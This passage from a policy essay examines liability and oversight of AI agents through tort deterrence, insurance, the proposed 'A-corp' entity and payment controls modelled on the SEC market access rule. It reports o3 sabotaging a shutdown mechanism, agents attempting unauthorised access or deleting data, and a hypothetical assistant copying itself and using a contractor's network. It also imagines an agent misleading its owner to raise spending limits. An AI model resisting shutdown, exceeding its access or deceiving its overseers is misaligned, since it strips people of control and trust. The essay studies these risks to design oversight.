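This result is limited evidence because the students were predicting their own behaviour in a survey, with no money at stake. Many law students also have more debts than assets, and in Shavell's model people with little to lose should largely ignore the threat of damages. Others might have avoided the risks anyway, in which case the threat of a lawsuit couldn't have deterred them. People often have their own moral reasons for doing what the law requires, according to a piece in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, about laboratory experiments by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel.

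Evidence from real accidents gives more support to deterrence. Schwartz's *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994) reviewed research on areas including workplaces, roads, hospitals and manufacturers, and concluded that tort law deters moderately, less than economic models predict but more than sceptics believe. Two decades of further research did not settle the question, and a review in Jotwell still called the answer "maddeningly inconclusive". The review covered work by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, who studied American states that limited the damages patients could win for malpractice. They found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after the limits took effect, which suggests that hospitals had been more careful when mistakes cost them more.

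Unlike the shop owner, a hospital can change how its staff work, has money to lose, and treats enough patients to learn how often things go wrong. An owner who has never seen her agent tell a harmful lie may not think about the risk. Liability would probably influence large companies that operate agents more than individuals who use them, though none of this research involved AI agents.

Liability can also deter less when several parties share it. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran experiments in which more than 200 people could earn real money by harming others. Under some rules that held a group liable together, people were as likely to cause harm as when they faced no liability. Some rules also encouraged them to act with as many other wrongdoers as possible.

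Sharing liability can discourage care. Suppose the advertising agent's owner, the software company, the model developer and the advertising site each have to pay a quarter of any damages. If one of them spends $500 on care that prevents $1,600 of expected harm, it saves itself only $400, so each would prefer that another one do it.

### Larger damages

When victims can trace only some of the harm, courts could make up the difference by awarding more in the cases they see. If victims trace 40 percent of harmful lies, a court could multiply the $200,000 by 2.5 and order the owner to pay $500,000. Her expected liability would return to $2,000, and she would give up the agent if she had enough money to pay the award. American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, but they seldom calculate them this way.

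In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman gave ordinary people injury cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to get caught. People did not award more when the chance was lower, and when asked directly, large majorities opposed adjusting penalties for it. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation, so courts could not fully make up for a system that traced only one case in twenty.

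Larger awards also don't raise the expected liability of an owner who can't pay them. If she has $20,000 and a 40 percent chance of being traced, her expected liability is $80 a year whether the court awards $200,000 or $500,000.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, would use punitive damages for a different purpose. He is concerned with AI catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. Since a court could not collect after such a catastrophe, he would have courts charge for the risk earlier, in smaller cases that came close to something worse. Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage in an incident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion. A court could add $1 million in punitive damages, which is the $10 billion multiplied by its probability.

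Weil's proposal is aimed mainly at companies that develop AI, which is sensible because a developer can retrain a model or delay its release. Charging the shop owner an extra $1 million would probably bankrupt her and would leave every other copy of the agent as dangerous as before.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make people take into account risks that exceed their assets. If the owner with $20,000 has to buy full cover for her advertising agent, a fair premium is $2,000 a year, before the insurer's own costs. The agent earns her only $1,000, so she gives it up. She also learns from the premium how large the risk is, which she might not have known.

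The law has to compel her to buy the policy. She would not buy it voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses above $20,000, which she could never pay anyway.

Shavell finds that the effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose reading the advertisements works. An insurer that can check whether the owner reads them could charge her $400 if she does and $2,000 if she doesn't, and she would read them and keep the agent. An insurer that can't check has to charge everyone the same. If the agent earned her $3,000 a year, she would pay the $2,000 premium and stop reading, because spending the $500 on reading would no longer save her anything. A richer owner who had been careful when her own money was at stake might become careless once she had to insure.

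Shavell thinks insurers can monitor equipment more easily than behaviour, and this applies well to agents. An insurer can confirm that an agent has a spending limit or uses an approved version of the software, but would find it much harder to confirm that the owner reads her alerts and thinks about them. Compulsory insurance would therefore favour precautions that do not depend on a person's attention, which may be an advantage because people often approve things without reading them.

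A government could instead require anyone who uses an agent to have enough money to pay for the harm it might do. Shavell (2005) examines such minimum asset requirements as another remedy for the judgment-proof problem. A rule requiring $200,000 would stop the owner with $20,000 from running an agent she could not control, but it would also stop her from running one she could control, which would be worth having if she took care.

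Another remedy is to extend liability to someone else. In 1984, Alan Sykes made an economic case for vicarious liability, explaining how it can give an employer a reason to prevent wrongs by employees who could not pay for them. Software has no money of its own, so it is like an employee who cannot pay. But Shavell adds that extending liability reduces risk only to the extent that the other party has assets and can control the person who causes the harm. The shop owner may have neither assets nor control over the agent.

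The company behind the agent is often a better party to hold liable. If 1,000 shops use the same advertising agent, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Suppose the company can spend $300,000 on a filter that cuts the risk at every shop to 0.2 percent. The filter would prevent $1.6 million of expected harm, so a company that had to pay for the harm would install it. No shop owner could do the same. But a start-up with $500,000 in the bank may be judgment-proof too, since it could not pay for even three of the ten lawsuits it should expect each year.

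### Punishing the agent

The remedies so far make a human or a company responsible for what software does. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will often fail because even careful developers and users will not know what their agents are about to do. Thin identity gives plaintiffs a human to sue, but Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agent's own decisions, which they think requires thick identity.

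They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Holding Wal-Mart liable may encourage it to choose and supervise its staff better, but it would be strange if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee knew about the attack in advance and could easily have prevented it. An AI agent may likewise be the only party that knows it is about to do something harmful.

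To punish an agent, a court has to know what counts as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the court has to punish both.

Software makes this much harder. In another of their stories, a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to authorising the connection. It is not clear whether a court should punish one copy, all 17, or the whole collection.

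Their proposed A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, is meant to make it unnecessary to answer that question. It would work roughly like this for the shop's advertising:

1. The owner registers an A-corp, discloses that she owns it and puts $20,000 into it. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives the A-corp's secret digital key. Only actions signed with the key, or with a more limited token issued under it, count as the A-corp's.
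3. The manager gives tokens to other agents. One might be allowed to write advertisements, and another to spend up to $100 on publishing them.
4. If any of these agents publishes a lie under the A-corp's name, the A-corp is liable. It can't escape by arguing that the agent exceeded its instructions.
5. The A-corp pays damages from its own assets. With less money, the manager can buy fewer advertisements and less computing power, and with none it can't run at all.

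Arbel and colleagues call the idea behind the last step the "resource constraint thesis". An agent needs resources whatever its goal, so a threat to its resources gives it a reason to obey the law. An A-corp that trusts the wrong agents would lose its money and disappear, so its manager would give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and monitor the rest. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with stable goals, even though nobody has worked out how many AIs each one contains.

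### Would an agent care about losing its money?

The proposal requires agents to notice that a lawsuit would interfere with their task and to act differently as a result. They do not need to feel fear or want anything in the human sense. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal consequences change.

Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found in one set of initial trials that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that they would never run again if shut down, those that already resisted did so more often. This supports the idea that some agents act to protect their ability to keep working. It is only partly reassuring, though, because an agent that sabotages an off switch might also hide money from a court.

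Responding to a penalty is easier in a simulation than under the law, because a simulation spells out the consequences. A real agent would have to consider a lawsuit that might never come, or might come two years later, long after an agent created only to run a weekend sale had finished. In DXRG's tests, trading agents rarely mentioned a fee that applied to every trade until the company moved the sentence about it to the top of their instructions. An agent that can overlook a certain, immediate fee may well overlook the possibility of a lawsuit years away.

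An AI manager also has a stake in the A-corp's assets only while it can use them. The assets ultimately belong to the human owner, who could withdraw them at any time. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner would not naturally let an AI spend the money on its own goals. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they wish. If the agent's only goal is to sell more kitchenware, it doesn't need a salary, because losing the advertising budget is enough of a threat. If it has some other goal, the owner might reasonably prefer to replace it.

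*The Static Agent Assumption* accepts that existing law can't identify AI wrongdoers but objects that the A-corp proposal assumes agents are persistent and stable when they are not. Arbel and colleagues could answer that they expect incentives and competition to produce stability, so they don't need to assume it at the outset. That answer works better for an A-corp that operates for years than for one whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months. A new model might have different goals and would take over the old one's key and bank account.

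Competition may also be too slow to remove careless A-corps. Suppose 1,000 careless A-corps run advertising agents that each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a ruinous lawsuit, and another 1,000 A-corps each spend $500 a year on precautions that cut the chance to 0.2 percent. After ten years, about 904 of the careless A-corps and 980 of the careful ones would still be in business. Each careless survivor would have saved $5,000 and could have used the money to lower its prices and take customers from the careful ones.

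### Limited liability brings the problem back

Arbel and colleagues would normally give an A-corp's owners limited liability, so they could lose their investment but not their other assets. They argue that making an owner pay more "supplies no deterrence" when she could not practicably have prevented the harm.

But liability can still affect whether she uses the agent. Suppose an owner has $300,000 and can't see what her advertising agent does. Under strict liability she expects to pay $2,000 a year, so she gives the agent up. If she can put it in an A-corp with $20,000, the most she can lose is $20,000 and her expected liability falls to $200, so she keeps it. Limited liability would remove the one useful effect that liability had on her.

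The A-corp would have to make up for this by being more careful than she was. It may be able to, because its AI manager can read every advertisement. But an A-corp with $20,000 is in the same position as a person with $20,000. Spending $500 on care would reduce its expected losses by only $160, so a manager trying to preserve its resources would not spend it. The A-corp would also lose its future profits if it closed, but at $1,000 a year, it would take more than 40 years of profits to make the care worthwhile. An agent could therefore understand and control everything it did, respond perfectly to incentives, and still choose to be careless.

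Courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps. They also say they are "not dogmatists" about limited liability, and would accept more liability for owners if experience showed it was needed. They favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents. An unregistered agent could leave the rival with nobody to sue, so some protection for owners may be justified.

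Compulsory insurance would fit the A-corp well. Every action an A-corp takes carries a signature, so it would have a record of which agent did what and with whose permission. An insurer could use the record to check whether a second agent reviewed each advertisement, which would be much easier than finding out whether a human owner was paying attention. The insurer could lower the premium if the reviews took place, giving the A-corp a reason to take care even if it had only $20,000.

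### Would A-corps help criminals?

LoPucki predicts that companies run by software would thrive first in crime. He also thinks a company would help software hide that it is software while it does business and builds up wealth.

Arbel and colleagues reply that their proposal would have the opposite effect. An A-corp would be a poor choice for a criminal because it would have to identify itself in every transaction and name its human owners. They also address the concern that A-corps would move to countries with lax rules, arguing that governments could control access to things A-corps need, such as American customers and computing power.

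This is a good reply for A-corps that register, but a criminal would try to avoid registering. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration will not be enough. Some people will lie about their agents, some businesses will prefer not to ask, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle does not choose whom to deal with. They therefore want the law eventually to require that agents dealing with the public be registered and that businesses check the registration. How well the proposal answers LoPucki depends mostly on whether governments enforce those duties. The A-corp itself would do little to stop someone who stayed outside the system or paid a front person to own an A-corp.

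Arbel and colleagues also discuss two larger fears about giving AIs property. The first is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop obeying anyone. They reply that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to rebel. The second is that A-corps might gradually come to own much of the economy. They reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Both replies depend on governments remaining able to take assets from A-corps, which would become harder as A-corps grew richer.

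A bill that Javier Milei's government sent to Argentina's Congress in May 2026 may provide a practical test. It would allow companies run by AI agents, but each would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and answer for its agents' harm with its assets. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the inventors of the A-corp, supports Milei's general idea but accepts that Harari's objection has force against this bill. It says the bill lacks the registry, digital keys and disclosure of owners that would let a victim work out which company's agent caused the harm.

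The version of Argentina's bill before Congress in July required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reported that the government had decided to change the bill after criticism, mainly the part on automated companies. In September, experts told the news agency EFE that Argentina risked becoming a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026).

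Unlimited liability for the promoter would solve part of the problem with A-corps. A promoter with $300,000 would again expect to pay $2,000 a year for the advertising agent and would have a good reason not to launch it. But a promoter with $20,000 would expect to pay only $200, so anyone who wanted to launch a dangerous agent could look for a promoter with very little money.

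## What can a payment system require besides a name?

A promoter with very little money can put their name to a dangerous agent and have almost nothing to lose. Besides asking for a name, a payment provider can refuse the agent's payments before any money moves. American regulators chose this kind of remedy for the stock market in 2010, after finding that brokers could be responsible for orders they knew nothing about.

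### Trading under a broker's name

Every order that reaches an American stock exchange carries a broker's identifier. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders to the exchange under the broker's identifier without going through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked access" when nobody checked the orders on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 percent of daily trading in US shares.

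The exchange always had the name of a broker, who was legally responsible for every order under its identifier. But the SEC found that the broker might know nothing about these orders and be unable to stop them. Some brokers trusted customers who said they had their own checks. In the SEC's example, a faulty program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

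The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, made brokers check each order before it reached the exchange. The checks had to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, looked like mistakes, or involved shares the customer was not allowed to trade. The broker's surveillance staff also had to receive an immediate report of every trade.

The broker had to have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. The broker could buy the software from another company, but that company had to be independent of the customer, and only the broker could adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that otherwise the customer would in effect be "policing itself". FINRA, which supervises American brokers, says on its *Market Access* page that the rule effectively ended naked access.

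The SEC estimated that hardware and software would cost 1,375 brokers an average of $16,000 each at first and $20,500 a year afterwards, or $22 million and then $28.2 million in total. One commenter estimated that suitable systems would cost a single company more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed, which brought the average down. It also accepted that the checks would slow trading and might limit what some smaller firms could do.

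Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC worried that competition would force them into it. Payment providers could face the same pressure, since one that restricts agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to make at least some restrictions compulsory.

### Why the rule did not save Knight Capital

Brokers had to comply with the rule starting in July 2011. In August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in an account whose $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The SEC could use the rule to punish Knight afterwards, but stopping the orders would have required working software.

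The rule left each broker to find out whether its software worked. Brokers had to review their checks at least once a year, and the chief executive had to certify them. Reviewers could have discovered that Knight's limit was disconnected by trying to exceed it. They would probably have missed the fault that started the losses, because Knight introduced it only days beforehand.

Exclusive control didn't help Knight either. It stops a customer from checking itself, but the faulty software was Knight's own, so the firm was checking its own work. A company that both runs an AI agent and issues the agent's payment card would be in a similar position.

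### Six requirements for an agent

If regulators wrote a similar rule for AI agents, the payment provider would take the broker's place. It could impose six requirements.

| Requirement | Part of control it supplies | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent's money | Stopping, when the money runs out | The owner funds it and the provider keeps it separate |
| Caps by amount, payee and time | Rough direction | The owner chooses them and the provider enforces them |
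| Mandates that expire unless the owner renews them | Stopping, when nobody is paying attention | The provider sets the longest term and the owner renews |
| Approval of the exact payment | Direction, a chance to stop, and some understanding | The owner approves and the provider checks that the payment matches |
| Limits the agent cannot change | None directly, but it protects the others | The provider |
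| Revocation that somebody has tested | Stopping on demand | The owner triggers it and the provider carries it out |

A separate account limits the owner's loss even if she never notices a problem. The kitchenware shop's advertising agent could not have spent $10,500 from an account containing $500. This works only if the account can't go into overdraft or refill automatically from her main account, and if she keeps track of the total across any such accounts she gives the agent. The account also doesn't limit other people's losses, since a $50 advertisement can lose a rival $200,000 in sales.

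An agent can get around a cap on single payments by making many small ones. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent needs approval for any order over $1,000. It could buy the 300 unwanted mugs in five orders of 60, at $840 each, without asking her. It might do so innocently, for example because the supplier's website limits order size. A weekly cap of $1,500 would block the second order. But a provider can add up only the payments it handles, so an agent with cards from three providers, each with that cap, could spend $4,500 a week.

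Caps by payee have a similar weakness. If the approved list includes a large online marketplace, the agent can buy from thousands of sellers the owner has never heard of. If the list is very short, the agent can't use a cheaper supplier it finds, and finding one may be why the owner wanted an agent.

Expiring mandates stop a neglected agent from spending indefinitely. The forgotten agent on its prepaid server would have stopped buying at the first missed renewal. Combined with a daily cap, expiry also limits the total an agent can spend without renewal. With a cap of $500 a day and a seven-day mandate, an agent that nobody checks can spend at most $3,500.

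But short mandates need frequent renewal. An owner with ten weekly mandates would face 520 renewals a year and would probably stop reading them. The provider could show her what the agent has bought since the last renewal and make her type a new limit into an empty box. This would take her longer, but she could still type the same number every week without looking at the purchases. If she is in hospital when a mandate expires, the shop may run out of stock.

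Of the six requirements, only approval of the exact payment shows the owner what the agent is about to do. She approves a particular payee, amount and basket, and the provider refuses the charge if any of them changes. AP2 supports this when the owner signs the final mandate herself. The main weakness is that owners may approve carelessly, like the paid testers who let through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

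Requiring two people to approve each request would help somewhat. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best display approved 24 percent of unsafe requests. If two such people decided independently, both would approve only about 6 percent. But they would be looking at the same screen, and each might rely on the other to read it carefully, so the share that both approve would be higher.

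These limits offer little protection if the agent can change them. An agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt. A limit in the operator's software is harder to ignore, but the operator can raise it, and so can the agent if it obtains the right password. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests in which a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

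The limit is therefore safest when the provider keeps it in a system that the agent's credentials can't open. An owner who gives the agent her full bank login removes this protection, because the bank will treat the agent's request for a higher limit as hers. The provider could accept reductions immediately but hold increases for a day and ask her to confirm them on her phone. Even then, the agent might tell her that an order failed and ask her to raise the limit, and she might agree without asking why the order was so large.

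Revocation may miss a credential that the owner has forgotten. The provider can find some of these by cancelling every credential it has issued to the agent and then trying to pay with each one. It can't do this for credentials from other providers.

### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

In June 2026, the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) took up several of these ideas in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. The report concerns AI that banks, insurers and other financial firms use themselves, so it would cover a bank's own agents but not the shop owner's.

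The FSB warned that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents, because staff may not know what an agent is doing or be able to intervene in time. One agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the best display typically took about 33 seconds to make a decision. At that speed, someone working seven hours without a break could check about 760 steps, or roughly two and a half tasks if each took 300 steps.

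The FSB also called it a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It suggested that people set an agent's boundaries in advance and step in at chosen points. For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it recommended approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and records of what the agents do. Firms should also be able to halt an agent or reduce its powers. They can use other AI systems to watch their agents, but people and firms remain accountable.

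It did not say what the "certain value" should be. Restricting direct access means a person has to carry out the payment. That might suit a bank agent that proposes a few large transfers a day, but it would make little sense for an agent buying $14 mugs.

The FSB also suggested investigating people who approve everything an agent recommends. Since most of the recommendations may be good, a firm would learn more by slipping in some bad ones and seeing who rejects them.

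The FSB (2026) lists more than 100 organisations and individuals that responded, including Visa, Mastercard and Binance. In its response, JPMorgan Chase calls oversight "distinct from accountability". Accountability requires an identifiable human owner for each system, while oversight means having ways to monitor the system and intervene. This is close to the difference between tracing an agent to a person and that person controlling it.

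JPMorgan agreed that human review has practical limits. For riskier agents, it suggested that software authorise or block each action as the agent attempts it, much as the market access rule requires for share orders. It also recommended finding out how an agent behaves when something it depends on stops working. For example, an agent whose card is frozen might keep retrying the payment when it should pause and ask a person for help.

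JPMorgan opposed a uniform set of controls for all agents. The bank has an interest in keeping its freedom, but its objection is reasonable, because a check that suits a $14 million transfer would be excessive for buying a mug. A regulator could instead require every agent to have some working limit and let firms choose the amount. JPMorgan also said that firms using other companies' agents may depend on those companies for the information they need to oversee the agents, and it asked for minimum standards for the suppliers.

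Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the FSB's list of risks but called it comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". Harm can also come from many accounts acting together. When 1,544 accounts in DX Terminal Pro bought the token FEET within an hour, each agent could have stayed within its owner's limits.

In its final report, published on 15 October, the FSB called for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask a human for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", which JPMorgan had opposed. It warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

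The practices are voluntary, but the law firm Linklaters wrote of the June draft that supervisors might eventually use it to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. That would affect many firms. TechInformed cites a 2026 survey in which 52 percent of financial industry respondents were already adopting agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

### Who answers for the provider's mistakes?

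If the shop owner is asleep and the provider's software can block a payment, the provider has more power to stop the agent than she does. The provider may use that power badly, by letting a bad payment through or blocking a good one.

A broker has a strong reason to check its customers' orders because it bears the immediate financial risk. A payment provider has less reason to check an agent's purchases, since the customer who gave the agent access will usually bear the loss. But making the provider pay for every mistaken purchase would be too strict, because it might stop serving agents altogether. If it makes a profit of $4 on a $4,200 order, one refund would wipe out its profit on 1,050 such orders.

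A fairer rule would hold the provider responsible for the limits it promised to enforce. If the owner had set a $400 cap and the provider let the $4,200 order through, the provider should refund her. If the order was within her limit, she would bear the loss first and could try to recover it from the operator whose software confused mugs with cases.

This division is less fair when the owner has not really chosen the limit. Many customers will accept whatever number the provider suggests, so a provider that suggests the full account balance is deciding for thousands of people. It could instead suggest twice the value of a typical order. An owner who usually spends $350 would then have a $700 limit, and the provider would have blocked the order for 300 mugs without her doing anything. Regulators could reasonably hold the provider responsible for careless defaults as well as for limits that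 don't work.

A provider that covers losses from the bad purchases it allows, but not from the good ones it blocks, will tend to block too many. If it refuses the shop's Christmas order on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the case until Tuesday, the owner may lose a weekend's sales. She could switch providers, but not in time for that weekend, so she needs a quick way to reach someone who can release the payment.

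The provider's power would also help victims. A rival harmed by the agent's advertisements would not have to find the owner before asking the provider to cut the agent off. But a dishonest rival could make the same request to disable a competitor, so the provider would have to investigate complaints before acting on them, unless the danger was urgent.

### Can a provider judge what a payment is for?

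The agent that falsely advertised that a rival's pans shed lead could have met all six requirements. The harm came from the advertisement, and the payments for it were lawful. The agent made small payments to an approved advertising site from its own account, under a current mandate. The owner might even have approved the exact payment, if the screen showed her the advertisement's price but not its text.

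The SEC faced a version of this problem with its market access rule. Detecting market manipulation can require knowing who the final customer is and what else they have traded, but a broker that serves other brokers may see only those brokers' combined orders. The SEC therefore let such a broker assign certain checks, including surveillance for fraud and manipulation, by written contract to a broker closer to the customer. The broker with access to the exchange was still responsible for the financial limits.

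Agents could have a similar arrangement. The payment provider would enforce the caps, and the operator, which can see the owner's instructions and the text of the advertisements, would check what the payments were for. But the SEC allowed this only between registered brokers, which it could inspect and punish. Most companies that operate agents have no such regulator, and some may earn more when their agents spend more, so assigning them this check would make sense only if somebody supervised them.

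The provider could instead ask to see the instructions. It would then learn a lot about its customers' private lives and businesses. AP2 tries to avoid this by giving each party only the documents it needs. Even the full conversation would not always be enough, since the provider could not know that the café's order for forty mugs was a one-off unless the owner had mentioned it.

Automatic screening for harmful purposes would also stop many innocent payments. Suppose one agent payment in 10,000 serves a harmful purpose, and the provider's software flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million payments, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones. Staff would have to review more than 100 innocent payments for every harmful one, often without the information to tell them apart.

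Payment providers can do better with narrower checks, such as refusing payments to known fraudsters or asking about a payment that looks nothing like the customer's earlier ones. A mistaken order for 300 mugs might stand out as unusual, but a $50 advertisement would not, whatever its content.

### Testing whether the principal can stop the agent

A provider can find out fairly directly whether the person on record is able to stop an agent. Telling her to press the pause button would show only that she has one, because she would already know that she needed to press it. The test should also measure whether she notices a problem without help. It could work like this:

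1. When the owner registers the agent, she states how much she could afford to lose through a single fault, and agrees to two unannounced tests a year.
2. The provider picks a random moment when the agent is allowed to spend, including at night if it works at night. It adds small fictitious payments to her account, one a minute. No money moves, and she receives only the usual alerts.
3. The provider records how long she takes to freeze the agent. The freeze has to come from her own device, with her fingerprint or something similar, so that the agent can't pass the test for her.
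4. The provider attempts a payment with every credential it has issued to the agent, to confirm that none of them still works.
5. It tells her that this was a test and asks her to change one instruction, such as removing a supplier. If the agent later tries to pay that supplier, she is not directing it.

The provider could use the result to set the agent's limits. If the owner can afford to lose $700 and takes 35 minutes to freeze the agent, the provider would let the agent spend no more than $700 in any 35-minute period. If she sleeps through the alerts for nine hours, the same $700 would have to cover any nine-hour period, or the provider could hold large orders until the morning. If she never responds, the provider could suspend the agent until she gets in touch. She could keep using an agent she rarely watches, but it would have less money to spend.

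The test would not reliably expose a front person. The cookware buyer's acquaintance could forward each alert to him and press the button when he told her to. Suppose a genuine owner responds in time 70 percent of the time, and the acquaintance and the buyer are each available just as often. If their availability is unrelated, the pair would pass 49 percent of the tests. After two years and four tests, the genuine owner would pass about three on average and the pair about two, which is too small a difference to prove anything. The provider would still learn how quickly somebody could stop the agent through the person on record, and could set the limits accordingly.

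Frequent tests could do harm, because an owner who has seen several may assume a real alert is another test. That is a reason to hold only a few a year and to tell her to treat every alert as real. An owner could install an AI monitor that alerts her only to unusual payments. If the monitor helps her freeze the agent in time, she should pass, because the test is meant to measure whether her arrangements work.

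A fraudster who watches her agent closely would pass easily. She would notice the fictitious payments within minutes, freeze the agent and change its instructions as asked, then go back to using it to cheat her suppliers.
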